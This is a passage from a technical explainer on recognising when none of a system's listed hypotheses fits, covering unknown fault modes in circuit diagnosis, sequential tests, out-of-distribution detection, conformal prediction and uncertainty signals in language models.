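| Third inverter stuck at 0 | 0.008 | 1 | 43.2% |
| First inverter stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Unknown fault in the first, second or third inverter | 0.001 each | 1/2 | 2.7% each |

The posteriors leave out combinations of two or more faults, which together have a probability under 2 percent. An unknown fault in the first inverter was originally as probable as that inverter being stuck at 0, but is now half as probable because it did not predict the output.

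De Kleer and Williams then suppose that an engineer changes the input to 1 and the output is again 0. All three known faults in the table predict this, so the probability that each inverter is in the unknown mode falls to 1.4 percent. Each successful prediction by a known fault halves the unknown mode's probability relative to that fault's, so ten of them would cut it about a thousandfold. This keeps the unknown mode from causing many false alarms.

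The unknown mode matters if the second output is 1 instead. An inverter stuck at one value would have made the output the same both times, so no known fault, or combination of them, explains both readings. A program limited to known faults would have no diagnosis left. Sherlock's rules would split almost all the probability about equally among unknown faults in the three inverters. The engineer could then set the input back to 0 and measure the signal between the second and third inverters. If that signal is 0, a working third inverter would have produced a 1, so the third inverter must be faulty. It may be passing its input through unchanged, but the program can locate the fault without a description of it.

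Sherlock handled circuits with up to 400 gates and four modes per gate, so there were up to 4^400 possible diagnoses. The program works on about five leading diagnoses at a time and ignores any that are less than a hundredth as probable as the best one. Fitelson and Thomason's urn example shows why ignoring improbable diagnoses could be dangerous, but Sherlock looks for new leading diagnoses when measurements contradict the old ones, so it can consider unknown faults again.

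Applied to Barnard's question about the penny, the 1/m rule gives heads a probability of one half. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that the assumption behind the rule is sometimes invalid. The assumption is tolerable in a digital circuit, where every measurement has two possible values, but medical findings have no fixed number of possible values. A doctor can record a temperature as "fever" or "no fever", or as one of fifty readings, and the probability of the recorded value under "something else" would be one half in the first case and one fiftieth in the second. The likelihoods under the listed diagnoses would change too, but usually by different amounts, so the catch-all's posterior would depend partly on how the doctor records the finding.

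### Comparing the patient with simulated patients

A *posterior predictive check* needs neither a prior nor a likelihood for "something else". It measures how unusual the real observations would be if the program's current beliefs were correct. Gelman and Shalizi recommend this kind of test. The program follows four steps:

1. It picks one of the listed hypotheses at random, in proportion to the posteriors.
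2. It simulates a set of observations from that hypothesis.
3. It calculates some summary of the simulated observations, chosen to reveal a misfit.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the simulated summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose the invented patient stays in hospital and has the same blood test every day for a week. The result is abnormal on 30 percent of days under A, 20 percent under B and 10 percent under C, and the days are independent. The test is abnormal on six of the seven days. Bayes' rule on the closed list raises A from 89 percent to 99 percent, because abnormal results are more likely under A than under B or C. But only about 4 in 1,000 weeks simulated from these updated beliefs contain six or more abnormal days, so the check finds a serious misfit even though the posterior for A is close to certainty.

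The figure of 4 in 1,000 is not the probability that the list contains the right diagnosis. Calculating that probability would again require a catch-all with a prior and a likelihood. The check also depends on which summary of the results is chosen. For example, a count of abnormal days might have looked ordinary even if the results had alternated between normal and abnormal. The check tends to be lenient, because the program tests its beliefs on the same observations it used to adjust them.

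The calculation also assumes that the doctor planned to look at exactly seven days. A doctor who checks every morning and raises the alarm at the first bad result has many chances to raise a false alarm. Continuous monitoring needs a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

### A running contest with a flexible predictor

One such test compares the hypothesis space with a *flexible predictor*, a rule that has no theory about the patient and learns from the observations as they arrive. Before each observation, the predictor states a probability for every possible result. After n observations, the program calculates

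R = (product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the actual results) / (likelihood of all the results under the best-fitting listed hypothesis).

A ratio well above 1 means that a rule with no theory behind it predicted the results better than any listed hypothesis can explain them, even with hindsight. One simple rule for the blood test estimates the chance of an abnormal result as the number of abnormal days so far plus one, divided by the total number of days so far plus two. The estimate starts at one half and then follows the results.

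| Day | Result | Predictor's probability for that result | A's probability for that result | Ratio R so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abnormal | 1/2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Abnormal | 2/3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Abnormal | 3/4 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | Normal | 1/5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | Abnormal | 2/3 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 6 | Abnormal | 5/7 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| 7 | Abnormal | 3/4 | 0.3 | 35.0 |

The denominator uses A's probabilities because A fits best throughout. The program rejects the whole list when R reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With α at 5 percent, the threshold is 20, which R passes on day 7.

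The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*, a result published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939. If one of the listed hypotheses is true, then

P(R ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A doctor can check R every day because the 5 percent limit covers the chance that R ever reaches twenty. To see why the limit holds, suppose A is true and a gambler starts with one coin. Each day, the gambler's money is multiplied by the predictor's probability for the result divided by A's. On the first day, the multiplier is 0.5/0.3 after an abnormal result and 0.5/0.7 after a normal one. The average multiplier is 0.3 × 0.5/0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 1, so the bet is fair, and the same holds on every later day. A gambler who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever turning one coin into twenty. R can never exceed the gambler's money, because the best-fitting hypothesis has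 at least as high a likelihood as the true one.

This method needs no prior for the catch-all, "something else", but it still needs a likelihood, which the predictor provides. The answer to Barnard's question changes with the evidence, from one half for the first result to about three quarters a few days later. The predictor must set each probability before the result is known, and its probabilities for the possible results must add up to one. A predictor that could adjust them afterwards would beat every hypothesis, including the true one.

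*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* applies the test to simulated physical systems, taking the numerator from a proposed revision of the current theory. When the current theory was adequate, the full method revised it unnecessarily 1.9 percent of the time. The rate was 6.8 percent for a version that revised whenever prediction errors looked large, and 5.9 percent for one whose numerator used poorly calibrated probabilities. Using the test repeatedly requires a stricter threshold at each revision. With an overall false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the method's formula gives thresholds of 40 for the first theory, 120 for the second and 240 for the third.

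The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a predictor that learns slowly can still miss a real misfit for a long time. Li and colleagues, who devised the earlier problem of sixteen labelled positions, use a predictor that counts the labels seen at each position separately. At every new position it has to start with a probability near one half, while a threshold rule that fits is right 92 percent of the time, so the predictor falls behind. In the example with two odd labels at position 15, this predictor would have left R far below 20, even though the exact calculation already favoured a kind of rule missing from the list.

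### Surprise and accumulated evidence

Li and colleagues distinguish surprise at a single observation from evidence against the whole hypothesis space. An observation can have a high surprisal even when the system's hypotheses are right. For example, if a correct hypothesis says that a device will display a random number from 1 to 1,000, every reading has a probability of one in 1,000, or a surprisal of about 10 bits. But a flexible predictor that starts with equal probabilities can't predict the readings any better, so R stays at 1 or below no matter how many readings come in.

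The blood tests show the reverse. Under A, an abnormal result has a probability of 30 percent and a surprisal of only 1.7 bits, so one is unremarkable. Six abnormal results in a week were enough to reject A, B and C together, because the predictor's probability for abnormal results rose as they accumulated, while the probabilities under the listed diagnoses stayed fixed. As Li and colleagues note, when the true explanation lies outside the hypothesis space, the logarithm of R tends to grow in proportion to the number of observations. A single odd result may raise it, but later ordinary results lower it again, as the normal result did on day 4.

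One observation can still be decisive. If every listed diagnosis gives a result a probability of one in 1,000 and the predictor gave it one half, R jumps to 500. This rarely happens with complicated findings, because a predictor with no theory has to spread its probabilities over many possible results. A high R also doesn't show what kind of explanation is missing. A laboratory machine that always misreads this patient's blood would produce the same seven results as an unlisted disease. Whether to start a wider search also depends on its cost.

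### A robot that discounts what it cannot explain

When a person wants something that a robot cannot represent, none of the robot's hypotheses about what the person wants is right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in a robot arm that carries a cup and that people can push to correct its path. The arm plans its path by weighing a few features, such as the cup's distance from the table. Each set of weights is a hypothesis about what the person wants, and the robot normally treats a push as evidence about the weights.

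Suppose a woman pushes a robot's arm because she wants the cup it is holding farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push happens to bring the cup slightly closer to the table. The robot infers that she wants the cup near the table and keeps it there for the rest of the task. Tracking uncertainty over the feature weights does not prevent this, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other and does not test whether any of them is right.

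Bobu and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that people avoid wasted effort. After a push, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the woman had wanted the cup lower, she could have pushed straight down with little force. She pushed mostly sideways, so wanting it lower is a poor explanation. The robot scores each push with

β = k / (2 × (actual effort − smallest sufficient effort)),

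where k is the number of joint forces the push can affect, seven for this arm, and effort is the sum of the squared forces. If the actual effort is 10 units and the smallest sufficient effort is 9, β is 3.5. If the smallest sufficient effort is 3, β is only 0.5. The robot compares this score with earlier recordings in which the researchers knew whether the push concerned a known feature. The less likely it is that the new push does, the less the robot changes its weights.

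To collect these recordings, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves, or its angle. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. β was significantly higher for corrections to known features, and close to zero for corrections to unknown ones. Even so, pushes meant to correct an unknown feature noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong thing.

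A second experiment, also with 12 participants, compared this cautious robot with one that learned from every push. The two performed equally well in the two tasks where the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting. In the other two tasks, where that feature was missing, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the ideal path. Participants also reported less unintended learning with it, although they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the cautious robot avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn that the woman wants the cup farther away.

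The later paper *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot estimates β together with the weights. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave the right objective a high probability and a high β. A real person's less exact demonstration still pointed to the right objective, with a somewhat lower β. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person, an objective the robot could not represent, left the probabilities spread almost evenly over all the objectives, with β at its lowest values. When β is zero, the robot treats every possible movement as equally likely whatever the person wants, much as Sherlock does with an unknown fault,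 so it learns nothing from the demonstration.

If β is low for every objective, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input and carry on. β alone isn't enough to choose between these responses, because a clumsy push about a known feature can look much like a careful push about an unknown one. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error, where a known objective happens to explain the input fairly well even though the person wanted something else. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, because a robot with many features can find some objective to fit almost any single push. It would then need many varied corrections to discover that no single objective explains them all.

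## Detecting unfamiliar cases in classifiers and language models

Sherlock and the robot arm could test their hypotheses because engineers had written those hypotheses down. A neural network that recognises diseases in X-rays has no written predictions to test. It has learned from labelled examples to turn an image into one number per disease, but those numbers don't give the probability of seeing that image if the patient had pneumonia. A language model does not even have a fixed list of diseases. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs that a case is unlike those the system can handle.

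### Scores from a classifier

A classifier gives each class a number called a *logit*, which is higher when the class matches the input better. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. These probabilities always add up to one, so softmax, like Bayes' rule on a closed list, divides all the probability among the listed options even when none of them fits.

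*Out-of-distribution detection* means recognising inputs that differ in kind from the training data. The simplest method uses the maximum softmax probability and treats a low value as a warning. Another score, *energy*, keeps the denominator that softmax divides by:

energy = −log(e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B) + e^(logit of C)).

The general formula in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also includes a temperature, which is set to 1 here. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), familiar inputs usually have strongly negative energy, and unfamiliar ones have energy closer to zero. Three invented patients show how the two scores differ.

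| Patient | Logits for A, B and C | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case of A | 9, 6, 4 | 95% | −9.1 |
| Undecided between A and B | 9, 9, 4 | 50% | −9.7 |
| Unlike A, B and C | 3, 0, −2 | 95% | −3.1 |

The maximum softmax probability flags the undecided patient but misses the unfamiliar one, and energy does the reverse. Subtracting 6 from every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, just as multiplying all the likelihoods by 10,000 left the posteriors unchanged. However, standard training evaluates a network only on its probabilities, so it doesn't ensure that unfamiliar inputs get low logits.

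Distance scores use the network's *features*, the long list of numbers it computes for each input just before the logits. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one such score, the Mahalanobis distance between a new case and the centre of each class. It counts a gap as larger in directions where the training cases vary little. A patient who could belong to either of two classes is fairly close to both centres, while an unfamiliar patient should be far from all of them.

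No score is best in every setting. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the maximum softmax probability beat the energy score on one network, the energy score was clearly better on another, and the highest raw logit beat both on a third. Choosing between them requires a set of unfamiliar test cases, which a hospital worried about diseases it has never seen does not have.

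The scores are also less reliable in the settings where diagnosis happens. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that they work well on benchmarks of varied everyday images but deteriorate when all the training data come from one field, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection. A rare disease that resembles a common one is an unfamiliar case that lies close to a known class, and *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that distance scores have particular trouble with such cases.

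Networks can also be very confident about inputs far from their training data. If the last layer only multiplies the features by fixed weights, doubling every feature doubles every logit. The unfamiliar patient's logits become 6, 0 and −4, so the probability of A rises to 99.7 percent and the energy falls to −6.0, making the patient look more familiar than before. This example shows that energy is also susceptible to overconfidence, though *VOLTA* (2026) describes it as less susceptible than softmax. A distance score would usually do better here, because doubling the features tends to move the patient away from all three centres.

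### Prediction sets that can be empty

*Open-set recognition* is the task of naming an input's class if that class is known and answering "unknown" otherwise. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, give the example of face recognition, where some photographs show people who are not in the gallery of known faces. Some methods do not classify inputs that look new, and others add a layer to the network that estimates the probability of an unknown class. Most of this research has aimed at accuracy without guaranteeing an error rate.

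*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set can be empty. It requires a score for how badly a case fits a label, and some past cases with known labels that the network did not train on. Suppose a clinic has nine such cases and scores each by its distance from the centre of the cluster for the disease the patient turned out to have. In order, the distances are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6.

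The clinic accepts a 20 percent chance that the set leaves out the true diagnosis. With n past cases ranked from the smallest score to the largest and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 1.8. A new patient's set therefore contains every disease whose centre is at most 1.8 away.

| New patient | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Prediction set |
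|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | A |
| Second | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | A, B |
| Third | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 | Empty |

A method that always picks the nearest centre would diagnose A in all three cases. Conformal prediction distinguishes a clear case, a case that could be either of two diseases, and a case that no listed disease fits at the chosen error rate.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the nine past patients and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's distance to the true disease is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the two largest. Patients with a listed disease therefore get an empty set at most 20 percent of the time, which limits false alarms. Lower error rates require more past cases. At 5 percent, the threshold would be the tenth-smallest score,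 but there are only nine, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and every set includes every disease. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 past cases. The guarantee also holds only on average across patients, so the method may do much worse for one disease than for another.

The meaning of an empty set depends on the score. Many applications use the softmax probability instead of a distance. If the set then included only diseases with a probability of at least 60 percent, the undecided patient in the earlier table would get an empty set, and the patient unlike A, B and C would get a set containing A. Anyone who reads an empty set as a sign that the patient's disease is not on the list would draw the wrong conclusion about both patients.

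### How often unseen classes appear

Ordinary conformal prediction can put only known labels in its prediction sets, so a set always misses the true label when that label is new. Xie and colleagues give an example in which, after 100 cases, the next has a 50 percent chance of belonging to a new class. Sets designed to contain the true label 90 percent of the time then contain it at most 50 percent of the time.

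The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the probability that the next case belongs to a class that has not appeared so far. It is M₁/n, where n is the number of cases so far and M₁ is the number of classes that have appeared exactly once. If a clinic has seen 200 patients and 12 of them each had a disease that no other patient had, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 percent. Each of those 12 patients would have brought a new disease if they had arrived last. If the order of arrival is arbitrary, their share of past patients is a reasonable guess for the probability that the next patient will have a new disease.

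This gives the catch-all hypothesis a prior based on data, but still no likelihood. The estimate also relies on the future resembling the past, so a new epidemic would make it too low.

Xie and colleagues build the estimate into conformal prediction by adding a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every unseen label. A set might contain A and the joker, or the joker alone. To decide whether to leave it out, one version of their method compares the new case with past cases whose label appeared only once. It calculates

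(1 + number of these cases that look at least as ordinary as the new one) / (n + 1).

In the clinic, this ranges from 1/201 for a patient who looks more ordinary than all 12 to 13/201 for one who looks stranger than all 12. If the clinic allows a 2 percent chance of wrongly leaving out the joker, it can drop it when at most three of the 12 look as ordinary as the new patient. As new labels become rare, the joker disappears from the sets and the method behaves like standard conformal prediction.

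### What no detector can promise

Conformal prediction limits false alarms without assuming anything about unlisted diseases, but it does not guarantee that any of them will be detected. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

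Perfect detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar cases can have identical features. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that it can be impossible even if the two never overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and a detector cannot distinguish the gaps that contain other familiar cases from those that contain unfamiliar ones. Collecting more examples does not solve this, because the gaps can be arbitrarily small.

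Detection becomes possible if unfamiliar cases always lie at least some known distance from familiar ones. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a familiar example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance if the familiar cases also occupy a region of limited size. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. The distance condition fails when an unlisted disease closely mimics a listed one.

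### Three signals from language models

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed set of classes whose centres a program could measure distances from. Researchers mostly use three other signals:

- *Sampling disagreement* is how much the answers vary when someone puts the same question to the model several times with some randomness.
- *Stated confidence* is the model's own rating of its answer, usually a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident".
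- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers.

*Semantic entropy* is a common measure of disagreement among sampled answers. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates −Σ q log₂ q, where q is each group's share of the samples. If three of five answers are asthma and two are acid reflux, the result is 0.97 bits. As *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains, the value for five samples runs from zero, when all agree, to 2.32 bits, when all differ.

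Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared all three signals on five Qwen2.5 models, using factual and mathematical questions. For the 842 test questions that had all three signals, they calculated *resolution*, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Perfect separation would score about 0.20.

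| Signal | Resolution | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.064 | 31% |
| Probe | 0.052 | 25% |
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 16% |

Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They tried three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five phrases, and a game in which models could pass on a question to avoid losing points for a wrong answer. Correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, below the 0.60 minimum the researchers had set. In the number format, 87 percent of responses were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27 percent of those same questions in the game.

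Part of the problem may be asking a model to state a probability. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), probabilities that a model wrote out led to the right classification for 81.5 percent of 200 professional texts, compared with 88.5 percent for probabilities calculated from how likely the model was to continue with various phrases. Users of the largest models have little information about how well confidence matches correctness. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, surveyed the reports that accompanied major model releases after GPT-4 and found none that measured it.

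A probe trained to detect one kind of problem should not be relied on to detect problems in general, because it can be extremely accurate at one task and close to guessing at a closely related one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly corrupted an earlier step in some of them. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes detected the corruption with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of the reported signals from the models' output exceeded 0.70. But the same probes were close to guessing at predicting whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong.

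Probes may also add little to simpler signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the question did. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the outside world as well as the model, so the activations need not contain it. Ghosh and colleagues looked at the earliest layers where their probes worked and found that, in 9 of 11 sets of factual questions, the probe did not beat a program that only looked at the words in the question.

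### When every sample leaves out the same thing

Sampling disagreement scored best in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, but it can miss cases where the correct explanation is not among those the model considers. Suppose a language model's answers for the patient in the first Bayes example follow the posteriors on the closed list, with A at 89 percent. Five samples would all name A about 55 percent of the time, and none would name the unlisted disease D. Semantic entropy estimates how widely the model's answers are spread, as Willis's entropy does for a differential. It has no equivalent of surprisal, which showed that A, B and C all fitted badly.

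Taking more samples from a model helps only if the model sometimes produces the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, calculate that if an answer has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each sample, five samples will all miss it 77 percent of the time. If the chance is zero, any number of samples will miss it. Samples from one model all share the gaps in what that model has learned.

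In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on four models and two sets of questions. They drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
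|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement that the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two different models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy collapses on these errors partly by definition, because the researchers selected them for their lack of disagreement. The collapse still matters in practice because such errors were as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or slightly more so, while errors that varied across samples became much rarer. Within the model families tested, sampling disagreement could therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grew.

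The probes performed better, though they did worse when the researchers trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other. Adding a second model helped because the two models usually had different gaps in their knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error on some questions, and Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of them. Both models would presumably fail on a disease missing from both sets of training data.

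### Unfamiliar or undecided

Samples may disagree because the question is ambiguous, because two answers are both good candidates, or because there is no good candidate. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not specify a sport. A model with information about only one champion might give the same answer every time, so agreement does not show that the question was clear.

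One way to separate these causes is to add information and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, clarified the question and measured how much the uncertainty fell. It fell most when the question had been ambiguous and least when the model lacked knowledge. By the same logic, if a test result that should distinguish asthma from reflux leaves a model's answers just as scattered, perhaps neither diagnosis is right. This extension to diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

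Probabilities over a fixed set of options are a poor guide to whether the right answer is missing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos and added "None of the above". Across six models, confidence in the chosen option stayed close to its original level, and the models mostly gave "None of the above" a probability near zero. This is the same softmax problem, even with an explicit catch-all among the options.

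Sadeghi and Becker's study comes closest to separately testing for cases where no option on the model's list fits and cases where the model is undecided between two options. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions and collected six answers to each. They compared a probe, which read the activations before the model began to answer, with the entropy of the first word or word fragment of the answer.

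The probe was better than entropy at identifying questions for which none of the six answers was right. This held in all three models when the questions they declined to answer were included, and in two of the three when only wrong answers counted. In no model was the probe better than entropy at distinguishing errors that varied between samples from errors the model repeated. So the activations seem to contain some information about whether the model can produce the right answer, but entropy, a simple measure of spread, works as well for detecting whether the model is undecided.

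This is encouraging but not conclusive. The models had declined to answer 68 to 92 percent of the questions with no right answer among the samples, so the probe may largely have learned to predict refusals. Only 33 to 71 wrong answers per model came with a right answer among the samples, and a few more samples would have moved some questions from one group to the other. All three models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and outsiders usually cannot read the activations of the largest commercial models.

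Scoring each candidate separately would give a more direct signal, because all the scores could be low at once. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence, which concerns one answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers. High confidence scores for two candidates would suggest that the case is undecided between them, while low scores for every candidate would suggest that the right one is missing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) shows that a probe can read a separate score for each option in a multiple-choice question. However, the researchers trained the probe to predict which option the model would choose, and did not test whether all the scores fall when the right option is absent.

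## Deciding when to switch

The decision to switch to a wider search depends on how badly the listed explanations fit, how much time and resources the search would take, and how long its results would be useful. For the invented patient, the probability of the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", rose from 1 percent to 56 percent. An unlisted disease was then more likely than not, but searching for it could still be a waste if the tests would take a week and the patient would recover in two days anyway.

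### What a wider search is worth

Li and colleagues, who devised the problem of sixteen labelled positions, treat switching as a purchase. Their word for it is expanding, because the learner pays for access to a larger set of hypotheses and recovers the price through better predictions later. Compared with never expanding, expanding now is worth

H × (p × D − (1 − p) × d) − c,

where

- p is the probability that the current list is inadequate,
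- D is the loss per step from keeping an inadequate list,
- d is the loss per step from expanding an adequate one,
- H is the number of steps left, and
- c is the price of expanding.

Suppose p is 0.56, as it was for the patient, and D is 0.5, d is 0.1 and c is 4. Expanding then gains an average of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.236 per remaining step. With 10 steps left, the total gain is 2.36, which is less than c, so expanding is not worth it. With the same evidence but 30 steps left, the total gain is 7.08, so expanding is clearly worth it.

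The formula can also give the lowest probability at which expanding pays:

p > (c/H + d) / (D + d).

With these numbers, p must exceed 83 percent when 10 steps remain but only 39 percent when 30 remain, so no single level of evidence is right for every case.

The formula assumes that the wider search always finds the missing explanation. If it succeeded only half the time, the gain over 30 steps would fall to 2.88, and the search would no longer be worthwhile. D is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how much better an undiscovered explanation would be.

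### A game with four causes of failure

To study this decision under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues turned their problem into a game. In each round, the learner predicts the label, 0 or 1, at one of the sixteen positions and then sees the label. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label, so a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. A full game lasts 40 rounds, about a third of which return to a position the learner has already seen. The game always shows the next position in advance.

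The learner starts out assuming a threshold rule, with 1s from some position upwards, and a few observed labels are wrong at random. Beyond that, one of four situations holds, and the learner never finds out for certain which:

- In 40 percent of games a threshold rule is correct, and every failed prediction is noise.
- In 20 percent, one or two positions permanently have the opposite label, so they are exceptions to the threshold.
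- In 15 percent, the threshold moves once during the game.
- In 25 percent, the true rule is an interval, with 1s between a lower and an upper end and 0s elsewhere.

The default predictor already allows the threshold to move, so only the interval lies outside what the learner is considering. The learner has four choices. It can carry on as before, with no penalty. It can record an exception, which means predicting one position using only the labels seen there. It can expand, replacing the default predictor with one that considers all four situations. Or it can wait for the announced label before deciding. The penalty is between 0.5 and 16 points for expanding and between 0.1 and 2 for recording an exception.

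The game has only 7,352 possible hidden states, so a computer can calculate each state's exact probability after any sequence of labels. Li and colleagues could therefore vary the price and the number of rounds left while holding the evidence fixed, and compare any learner with a reference policy that is very close to optimal.

### One history, several best actions

In the earlier example history, two odd labels at position 15 suggest either an interval or an exception, and nobody has seen position 16 yet. Suppose 30 scored rounds remain, and expanding lowers the score by 4, recording an exception by 0.5 and waiting by 0.1. If the game has announced that position 16 comes next, the expected scores are as follows.

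| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carry on | −15.62 |
| Expand now | −13.32 |
| Record an exception now | −12.86 |
| Wait for the label at 16 | −12.53 |

Waiting is best because the interval and the exception predict different labels at position 16. Seeing that label before choosing adds 0.43 points, or 0.33 after subtracting the penalty for waiting.

If the game announces position 2 instead, waiting is worth nothing because both explanations predict a 0 there. The best action is then to expand immediately, even though the observations and the probabilities of the explanations are the same as before. The announced label doesn't count towards the score, so when position 2 is announced, position 16 is first seen in a scored round. This is probably why expanding becomes more attractive.

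The best action also depends on the penalty for expanding. With position 16 announced, raising that penalty from 0.5 to 16 changes the best action from expanding to waiting and then to recording an exception. A rule that used only past observations would have to choose the same action in all three cases.

Waiting has value only if the next observation could change the decision. For the invented patient, a result due tomorrow is a good reason to postpone a wider search if A and an unlisted disease would produce different results. Otherwise, postponing only loses a day. Further waiting also brings diminishing returns. When Li and colleagues let the reference policy look at more labels that could separate the explanations, the second label added 0.045 points on average and the third added 0.017.

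### An exception or a new rule

Recording an exception takes little effort, but only a new rule changes the predictions for positions nobody has seen. A list of exceptions also gets longer with every new anomaly, even when one rule of fixed length could explain them all.

Once the evidence has established a rule, expanding beats recording an exception when

n × g × H > (price of expanding) − (price of an exception),

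where n is the number of positions that the rule predicts and the exceptions do not cover, and g is the average loss per round from each of them. In the game, a single repeated anomaly at the top end is enough to make an interval more probable than an exception. Expanding usually requires more. With two anomalous positions, it is best only if the difference in price is at most 0.20 points per remaining round. With five, the limit is 0.56. At prices of 4 and 0.5, the difference is 0.175 per round when 20 rounds remain, so two anomalies justify expanding. When 10 remain it is 0.35, and two are not enough.

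The number of anomalies matters mainly because it indicates how many unseen cases the rule covers. Li and colleagues showed this with histories that always had two anomalous positions, one at each end of a stretch whose middle nobody had observed. Lengthening the stretch from two positions to five raised the limit from 0.14 to 0.68. Similarly, a clinic that has seen two unexplained rashes has more reason to look for a common cause if it expects many similar patients.

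Surprise is a poor guide to when to switch. In a second game, where labels took sixteen ordered values, Li and colleagues compared three histories with the same total deviation from the expected values. The most surprising observation was a single large deviation that did not recur, and the best response was to ignore it, whatever the price. A deviation that recurred at one position called for an exception, and deviations that followed a common pattern called for expanding.

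When the penalty for expanding is very small, expanding can make sense even without an anomaly, so an expansion that turns out to have been unnecessary is not always a mistake. With a penalty of 0.0125 points per remaining round, the reference policy expanded in 98 percent of the games where the threshold rule was correct. It did so in 7 percent at a penalty of 0.1, and in none at 0.4.

### What small transformers learned

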